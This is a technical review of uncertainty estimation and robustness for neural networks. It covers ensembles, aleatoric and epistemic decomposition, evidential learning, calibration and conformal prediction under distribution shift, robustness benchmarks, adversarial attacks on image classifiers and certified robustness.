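The more speculative part of the explanation is that a wide network acts like an ensemble because it averages over many internal units. Kirsch took one wide network trained on handwritten digits and selected ten parts of it that could each still classify the digits. These parts disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, which suggests that the output of a large network can hide internal disagreement. But the entropy of the parts' average prediction was worse at OOD detection than the entropy of the original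 network's prediction. Kirsch regards the results as consistent with the hypothesis but not as proof.

Low disagreement also occurs outside image classifiers. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that networks for graph data kept agreeing under covariate shift even as their errors grew. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether the collapse in large models can be countered without the computation that full ensembles require.

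### What a small ensemble cannot express

Part of the problem comes from the decomposition of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that a finite number of predictions can produce only certain combinations of the two.

The restriction is easiest to see when every member is completely certain, so that aleatoric uncertainty is zero. With five members and two classes, the votes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so epistemic uncertainty can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673. Any value in between requires at least one member to be less than certain, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

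Christensen and colleagues studied ensembles in which all members are certain except one, which divides its probability between two classes. If it gives one of them probability s, the aleatoric uncertainty is

$$\text{aleatoric} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[s \log s + (1-s)\log(1-s)\right] \le \frac{\log 2}{N}$$

The bound is 0.139 for five members and 0.014 for fifty. The researchers proved it for these ensembles with any number of classes. For two classes, they also proved that no other set of N predictions with the same total uncertainty has less aleatoric uncertainty, up to the highest total these ensembles can reach. For three or more classes, this second result is a conjecture supported by simulations, so the general claim that log(2)/N limits the whole region of impossible combinations of total and aleatoric uncertainty rests partly on conjecture.

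The boundary matters most when a model is confident. If an ensemble's average prediction is 98% "dog", its total uncertainty is 0.098. The table shows the largest possible epistemic share, which occurs when all the doubt comes from one member.

| Members | The doubting member's probability of "cat" | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
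| 10 | 20% | 0.050 | 0.048 | 49% |
| 50 | 100% | 0 | 0.098 | 100% |

In this range, an ensemble of five therefore always yields more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range. Christensen and colleagues consider this only part of the cause of epistemic collapse. Small ensembles also underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average, so the estimate can rise as members are added even if the underlying disagreement stays the same.

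One study tested ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, using networks with about 4 million to 41 million parameters. Three classes of each dataset served as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. As the networks grew, both uncertainty estimates fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20% for the largest models. But the larger networks were better at detecting the OOD classes.

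These results are compatible because AUROC depends on the ranking of the inputs, not on the size of the estimates. A large network with low epistemic uncertainty may therefore still detect OOD inputs, but a threshold chosen for a small network could miss most of them when applied to a large one.

The aleatoric estimate also often detected OOD inputs better than the epistemic one. The formula counts uncertainty as aleatoric whenever the ensemble members share it, even if an unfamiliar object caused it.

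### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, concluded that the decomposition fails to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. They tested 12 methods that produce several predictions or a distribution over predictions. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

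Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous kinds of images are also underrepresented in ImageNet, so the model learns less about them. To estimate the unavoidable part, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement between human annotators with the models' epistemic uncertainty under a different decomposition, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the formulas caused the much higher correlations, though their estimate itself relies on the models' epistemic uncertainty.

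One recommendation is to use separate scores for separate tasks. Mahalanobis distance was almost uncorrelated with human disagreement, and its rank correlation with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15. It detected corrupted ImageNet images best, but it was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger.

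De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation between two estimates doesn't show that either is wrong. If the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. They propose two other requirements:

- **Consistency:** each estimate rises and falls with the uncertainty it is meant to measure.
- **Orthogonality:** neither estimate responds to the other kind of uncertainty when the two true uncertainties are unrelated.

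Consistency alone is not enough. Someone could report total uncertainty under both names, and it would track both kinds without separating them.

The true uncertainties can't be observed directly, so de Jong and colleagues changed them one at a time. Training on less data should raise only epistemic uncertainty, and randomly changing training labels should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. In both experiments, they measured how strongly each estimate correlated with the model's error rate. The table shows the results for a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, using the standard decomposition.

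| What changed | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.947 (ideal: 0) |
| Share of random labels | 0.015 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |

Both estimates met the consistency requirement, but only the epistemic estimate met the orthogonality requirement. The aleatoric estimate failed it because it changed with the amount of training data almost as closely as the epistemic estimate did. A high aleatoric estimate therefore doesn't show that more data would be useless.

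This tests separation better than correlation across images does, but it uses averages over whole datasets. De Jong and colleagues note that good results at that level don't guarantee separation for individual inputs, which is what a monitor needs. Reducing the training data also gives the model fewer examples of its known classes, which is different from showing it a new class. An epistemic estimate could therefore pass both tests and still be zero for the airplane.

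How the networks were trained matters too. De Jong and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 ensemble trained from scratch with one whose three members all started from the same network pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained ensemble's estimates of epistemic uncertainty were very low, and its average error on the four measures was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for the ensemble trained from scratch. Pretraining may explain some of the conflicting findings, since Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet.

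Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, also found that separation got worse with pretrained networks. Their main proposal is to report which classes the members disagree about. If half of an ensemble chooses "no disease" and half chooses "mild disease", mutual information is 0.693. It is the same if the other half chooses "severe disease", although that disagreement is more dangerous. They approximate mutual information by a sum with one term for each class:

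$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{Var}(p_k)}{\text{mean}(p_k)}$$

In both examples, the two disputed classes contribute 0.25 each, so the sum is 0.5 instead of 0.693, because the approximation is less accurate when members disagree strongly. Toure and Stephens tested the method on photographs of eyes, sending the most uncertain cases to a person. Using the terms for serious disease instead of ordinary mutual information reduced a measure of missed serious cases by 34.7%. The method helps only when members disagree, and it provides no way to detect a disease outside the list.

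### Can one network report both kinds of uncertainty?

Evidential deep learning tries to avoid the cost of multiple predictions. Instead of one set of class probabilities, a single network outputs a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. In the standard version, the network assigns each class k an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$, which works like a count of examples supporting that class. With K classes, the prediction and the uncertainty u are

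$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

The table shows three possible outputs of a cat-dog classifier.

| Evidence for "cat" | Evidence for "dog" | Probability of "dog" | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 49 | 49 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 98 | 99% | 0.02 |

The network can therefore distinguish no evidence from equal evidence for both classes. Ideally, it would assign an airplane no evidence for either class, but an airplane that shares features with dogs may get the output in the last row.

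Shen and colleagues showed that the evidence doesn't behave like a count of training examples. For a wide class of these methods, ideal training drives the evidence for each class toward

$$e_k = \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda}$$

where p(k|x) is the true probability of the class and λ is a setting that controls how strongly training favors low evidence. For a clear photograph of a dog, the target at λ = 0.01 is 100 units of evidence for "dog", whether the network has seen a thousand examples or a million. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore doesn't disappear even with unlimited data. In experiments, it stayed almost constant as the researchers added training data, although accuracy improved.

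The developer's choice of λ also changes the result. For a picture with a true probability of 50% for each class, ideal training gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.040 at λ = 0.1 and 0.005 at λ = 0.01. The aleatoric estimate also changes, even though the picture is equally ambiguous in both cases.

Shen and colleagues therefore see these methods as a form of energy-based OOD detection. In versions where the network's exponentiated logits serve as $e_k + 1$, the logarithm of S is the negative of the energy score, so u and energy rank inputs in the same order. Training makes S large for ID inputs, but makes S small for OOD inputs only if the training data include OOD examples. This explains how evidential methods can perform well on OOD benchmarks without measuring what the model has yet to learn.

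Their proposed solution goes back to training several networks, each on a random subset of the data, and then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. Only the evidential network is needed after training. The combined method was among the best they tested at both OOD detection and finding errors, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training data grew.

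Later work has mostly reinterpreted evidential uncertainty. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, describe it as "distributional" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities when the network's parameters are fixed, and accept that it doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning but repeats the advice to treat the resulting uncertainty as a useful heuristic, not an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies a separate training problem. The network can't learn from an example to which it assigns no evidence, because the training signal vanishes.

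Evidential learning can still be a useful heuristic for catching errors. In the ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, two evidential methods were considerably better than the others at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They lost this advantage when the score also included the accuracy of the accepted answers, because their classifiers made more mistakes overall.

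## Do calibration and coverage guarantees survive a change in the data?

A detection score ranks inputs, but a user deciding whether to act on an answer also needs to know how often such answers are wrong. Calibration and conformal prediction both attach an error rate to a network's output. They estimate it from labeled examples that the network did not train on, so they depend on later inputs resembling those examples.

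### Confidence that matches accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers sort a classifier's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose one bin holds 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 70 of them are correct. The gap is 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

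If another 300 answers have 60% confidence and 180 of them are correct, the gap in that bin is zero, and the ECE is 100/400 × 0.20 = 0.05.

Developers usually correct miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by the number T that makes the correct labels in a validation set most likely. In a two-class problem, T = 2.6 lowers a confidence of 90% to 70%. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes.

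Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were mostly overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.013. One likely cause of the overconfidence is that a large network can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident after it has learned to classify almost every training image correctly. Temperature scaling assumes that the validation and test data come from the same distribution.

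A classifier can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help find errors. Suppose two classifiers each get 70 of 100 answers right. The first gives every answer 70% confidence. The second gives 50 answers 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, and gives the other 50 answers 50% confidence and gets 25 right. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second classifier's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check first. The second also has a better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Computed from the confidence in each chosen answer, the score is 0.21 for the first classifier and 0.17 for the second, where lower is better.

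Temperature scaling can't turn the first classifier into the second. With two classes, it never changes which of two predictions has the higher confidence. With more classes it can, but it still applies the same correction to every input.

### Why calibration changes with the data

Calibration depends on both the classifier and the data distribution. Suppose a classifier's answers with 90% confidence are correct for 95% of daytime photographs and 45% of night photographs. If 10% of these answers are for night photographs, their overall accuracy is 90% and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. If that share rises to half, accuracy falls to 70%, as in the bin above, even though neither the network nor the correct label for any photograph has changed.

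*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption grew, whatever the method. The table gives the median ECE across the corrupted datasets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the datasets exceeded.

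| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but much less than on ordinary ones, and ensembles stayed better calibrated. When the researchers randomly replaced some input values in a dataset of online advertisements, temperature scaling increased the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

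### Are newer vision models better calibrated?

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older ImageNet classifiers with three more recent ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found that the recent models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older transformer with 81.8% accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

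On corrupted images, the recent models' accuracy fell, but so did their calibration error. This is partly because the models were underconfident on clean images, and corruption lowered their accuracy more than their confidence. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 90%. If corruption lowers confidence to 76% and accuracy to 78%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, although the model now makes more than twice as many mistakes.

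The same arithmetic explains how temperature scaling can make calibration worse. If developers raise a model's confidence to match its accuracy on ordinary images, the model becomes overconfident when its accuracy drops. Hekler and colleagues saw this with EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

These results did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the models on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose along with classification error for every architecture. They suspect that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, but did not test the possible causes separately.

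In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied calibration under changes that occur in practice, such as new scanners, hospitals and patient populations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and an ablation suggested that the pretraining, not the models' size, was the reason.

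For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data, but it often made calibration on ordinary images worse. The textures may push the correction toward lower confidence, which would help calibration when a shift reduces accuracy but hurt it on ordinary images. For ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse under shift too. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better.

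The right temperature depends on how far accuracy will fall, and measuring that requires labels from the new source. A developer who knows only the original data therefore can't tell how much to correct.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. This rate is called coverage. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure, here with 99 calibration examples and a target error rate α of 10%:

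1. Give each calibration example a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the n scores and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new input, compute the score that each class would have if it were correct, and include every class whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

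If the cut-off is 0.8, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. A picture with probabilities of 70% for "cat", 25% for "dog" and 5% for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}. A picture with 95% for "dog" gets {dog}.

The guarantee is

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where X is the new input, Y its correct label and C(X) the prediction set. The upper limit also requires a rule for breaking ties between scores. The proof needs only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

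Nothing in this argument requires a good classifier. A poor one also reaches 90% coverage, but with larger sets.

### What the 90% is an average of

The coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the correct label for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Without further assumptions, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input only by giving uselessly large sets. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that average coverage doesn't imply coverage for subgroups.

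Coverage can also differ by the size of the prediction set. Suppose 50 of 100 inputs get a set with one label, and that label is correct for 42 of them. The other 50 get larger sets, and 48 of those sets contain the correct label. Overall coverage is 90%, but a user who acts only on the single-label sets is wrong 16% of the time.

Finally, the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the long-run coverage of a single cut-off varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

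### How the guarantee fails

If group B grows from 10% to half of the population, coverage in the example above falls from 90% to 50%. The cut-off stays the same, so users won't necessarily see larger sets that would alert them to the change. For an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier, coverage is zero at any cut-off, because no set of the classifier's labels contains the right one.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the loss of coverage on 1,503 records of the noise from aircraft wings. The task was to predict a number, so the method produced intervals instead of sets of labels. Average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data. It fell to 82.2% when the researchers resampled the test data to make some input values more common, although the intervals were as wide as before.

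Changes outside the laboratory can disrupt coverage more. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage met its target on ordinary tissue images but missed it on images from a new source and when only the class proportions changed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined business data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. With a target of 90%, coverage ranged from 84% to 99.9% on validation data but from 12% to 100% on later data. Good validation results therefore did not show which models would fail.

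### What each repair has to know

Several methods restore some or all of the coverage, but each needs information about the new data. The table assumes a 90% target.

| Repair | What the developer needs | Coverage on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| New calibration set | Labeled examples from the new source | 90% |
| Reweighting | How much more or less common each input has become | 90%, if the weights are right and only the inputs have shifted |
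| Fixed weights | A good guess about which old examples resemble the new data | 90% minus a limited loss |
| Pseudo-labels | Unlabeled inputs from the new source, and a limit on the shift | Above a lower bound that depends on the shift and the classifier |
| Online adjustment | The correct label after each prediction | 90% on average in the long run |

**Reweighting** is the method of Tibshirani and colleagues. Each calibration example gets the weight

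$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and the cut-off is chosen from the weighted scores. When group B grows from 10% to 50%, its examples get a weight of 5 and those of group A get 0.56. Among 100 calibration examples, the ten from group B then count for half of the total, which raises the cut-off until most of their correct labels are included. The price is a less stable cut-off. By a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw², these 100 examples are worth only about 36 unweighted ones.

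In the experiment on wing noise, using the true weights brought average coverage back to 90.8%. When Tibshirani and colleagues instead estimated the weights by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, coverage was 91.0%. But the data had only five input variables, and estimating the weights for images is much harder. The method assumes pure covariate shift and that the old source could have produced every new input, so it offers no guarantee for new classes.

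**Fixed weights** don't require knowing the shift exactly. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the developer give each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1 in advance, for instance a higher one to recent examples. For independent examples, they proved that

$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i w_i \,(2d_i - d_i^2)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

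Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration example $i$ and that of the new example. This is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose there are 50 old examples with d = 0.2 and 50 recent ones with d = 0.01. With equal weights, coverage falls by at most 19 points, to no less than 71%. Giving the old examples a weight of 0 reduces the maximum loss to 2 points. Actual coverage may be better than the bound, especially if the drift affects only inputs that the model does not use. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

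However, the developer usually doesn't know the distances. If the data suddenly become completely different, every distance d is 1 and the bound allows coverage to fall almost to zero. Unlike with reweighting, a poor choice of weights doesn't harm coverage if the data are exchangeable.

**Pseudo-labels** replace missing labels with the classifier's own predictions. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use them to calibrate on new images, partly randomizing the labels when the classifier is uncertain. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The guarantee requires a limit on the shift because the pseudo-labels are wrong when the classifier is confidently wrong about the new images.

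**Online adjustment** makes no assumption about how the data change. Barber and colleagues credit it to Gibbs and Candès (2021). After each prediction, the method checks whether the set contained the correct label and updates the working error rate $\alpha_t$, which determines the next cut-off:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma \,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

The term $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, making later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits balance one miss, so coverage settles at 90% over time.

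Online adjustment needs labels soon after each prediction, and a monitor for rare dangerous inputs may never receive them. It also controls coverage only on average over the long run, so individual predictions can still be bad. For example, a method that outputs every possible label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has 90% coverage. In the pandemic data, online adjustment restored average coverage even under severe shift, but *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* reports that the sets became much less informative.

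### Answering only some of the questions

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains or asks a person. Here "coverage" instead means the share of inputs that the system answers, and "risk" means the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve shows the risk and coverage at every threshold.

Suppose a classifier has ten answers, and its fifth, eighth and tenth most confident answers are wrong. If it gives all ten, coverage is 100% and risk is 30%. If it gives only the top five, coverage is 50% and risk is 20%. If it gives only the top four, risk is zero. A classifier that has the same confidence in all ten answers can only abstain at random, so its risk stays at about 30% however few it gives, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

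The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, but choosing a point on it requires labeled data, and the error rate at that point may change after a shift. In the earlier example, a developer who accepts answers with 90% confidence expects 10% of them to be wrong. When half of those answers concern night photographs, 30% are wrong, though the system may answer as many questions as before.

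Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences with about 80% accuracy, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the classifier tends to be less confident on unknown bacteria than on known ones.

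## What do robustness tests show about conditions that were not tested?

The error rates from calibration and conformal prediction hold only if later inputs resemble the calibration data. Robustness tests deliberately break that condition. Developers alter the inputs or collect them from a new source, then measure how many answers are still correct. What a good result establishes depends on the test:

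| Test | Inputs | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Ordinary images with added noise, blur or similar damage | High average accuracy under the listed corruptions |
| Natural shift | Data from new hospitals, cameras, users or periods | High accuracy on the new sources in the test |
| Worst case | Images changed slightly in order to cause an error | The attacks tried found few errors |

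### Average accuracy under listed corruptions

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's error under each one by that of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and averaged the 15 ratios. ResNet-50's average was 77%. On uncorrupted images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so its advantage was smaller on corrupted images.

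Those figures are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) compares more recent models, each with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives an error, so lower is better. ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of objects.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
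| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 71.8 | 78.6 |

DINOv2 was more robust to corruptions than SigLIP 2, but it was 12 points less accurate on ObjectNet. A developer who chose between them by ImageNet-C results would have picked the worse model for unusual photographs.

An average can also hide large differences between corruptions. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP correctly classified 55.0% of images with altered brightness but only 13.0% of those with Gaussian noise. Its average over all 15 corruptions, weighted equally, was 25.7%. For a camera that mostly produces noisy pictures, 13% would be a better estimate of CLIP's accuracy.

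The list also leaves out many common changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no rotations, translations or partly hidden objects. A network that handles one corruption may not even handle similar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types. They ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how networks handle corruptions they were not trained on.

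Developers can test other changes without collecting new labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far nine kinds of edits moved the features of six CLIP and DINOv2 models. Average accuracy on the edited versions of an image fell roughly linearly as the features spread out. Developers can therefore predict how much accuracy an edit will cause a model to lose, but only for edits they think to test.

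### Data from new sources

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. A network trained to detect tumors in tissue images was 93.2% accurate on images from the hospitals it was trained on and 70.3% accurate on images from a new one. A classifier of toxic comments was 92.2% accurate on average, but 56.0% accurate on comments about the demographic group where it did worst.

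A more recent experiment with the tumor data gave a similar result. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), accuracy was 96.6% on new images from the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two other hospitals. Testing only at the first of these two would have overestimated accuracy at the second by 11 points. The network was an older design trained from scratch, so the figures are weak evidence about large pretrained models. But pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP did poorly on the wildlife and satellite images in WILDS until researchers trained it further on those tasks.

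Accuracy can drop on new data because of the shift or because the new data is harder. In Koh and colleagues' example, heads of wheat are harder to find in photographs where the plants grow close together. To separate the two causes, they trained one model without images from the new region and another on a mixture that included them, then tested both on that region. The first reached 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower figure.

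WILDS can't show how often a change of source causes harm, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which accuracy fell sharply. They left out several real shifts that made little difference, including a change of location for a system that recognizes objects on roads. They also warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another. Three training methods designed for shifts all improved accuracy on the comment data by 10 to 14 points for the group with the lowest accuracy. On the tumor data, all three did worse on average than ordinary training, although results varied a lot between training runs.

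### Small variations of easy questions

Even a slight rewording can matter for general-purpose language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 current models every question six times.

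From these answers, they estimated how often a single answer is correct and how often a model gets a whole family right, which requires four correct answers to each of the four variants. The second measure is much stricter. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct only 33% of the time.

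The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of question families on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Nearly every model could answer at least one question in every family, so a test that allowed several attempts would not have shown these differences.

If a model failed because it lacked an ability, it would tend to fail all four variants of a question together, but Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency to do so. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered a single variant correctly all four times in 93.8% of cases. If its failures on different variants were independent, it would pass all four variants in 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of families. It actually passed 80.5%. Success on three variants was therefore only weak evidence about the fourth.

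About 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and more reasoning before answering helped much less with these errors than with text. In another 8%, the model missed a detail that the researchers had changed, and it solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could easily miss such questions because they look almost the same as ones the model has seen.

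These rates don't show how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. People were 90.8% accurate on the original question from each family, but the researchers did not test whether people answered consistently across repeats and variants.

### Searching for the worst case

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Tests on ImageNet commonly let the attack change each red, green or blue value by at most 4/255 of its full range, a change that is hard to see.

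Random noise is far less harmful than an attack of the same size. As a simplified example, take a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the difference between two logits is a linear function of these values, and a change of 1 in any value moves the difference by 0.01. If every value goes up or down by 4/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the difference typically moves by about 0.06. If an attacker chooses the direction for each value, the effects add up to 23.6, much more than the difference of 3 that made the cat-dog classifier 95% confident in "dog". Good accuracy under random noise therefore doesn't imply good accuracy under attack.

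The most common defense is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The 30 ImageNet models, published between 2019 and 2024, had an average accuracy of 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack. On ordinary images, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than normally trained networks with the same architectures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.3% under attacks that could change pixel values by up to 8/255.

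Attacks can find errors but can't prove that none remain, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one defended classifier correctly classified 423 of 1,000 ImageNet images under an attack called PGD, but only 388 under AutoAttack. The network and the limit on the size of the image changes were the same, so the lower figure came from a better search, and an even better search might find more errors.

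Results also depend on how the test measures the size of a change. Another CIFAR-10 test in RobustBench limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) to 0.5. This test allows a change of 0.4 to a single value, which is far above the 8/255 limit in the other test. It excludes a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values, which the other test allows, because that change has a length of 1.74. A model can therefore do well on one test and still be vulnerable to changes that only the other allows.

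### Proving that no small change matters

Certification proves that no change within a stated set alters the classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a method that works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and answers with the most common class. This answer can't change as long as the input moves by a Euclidean distance of less than

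$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

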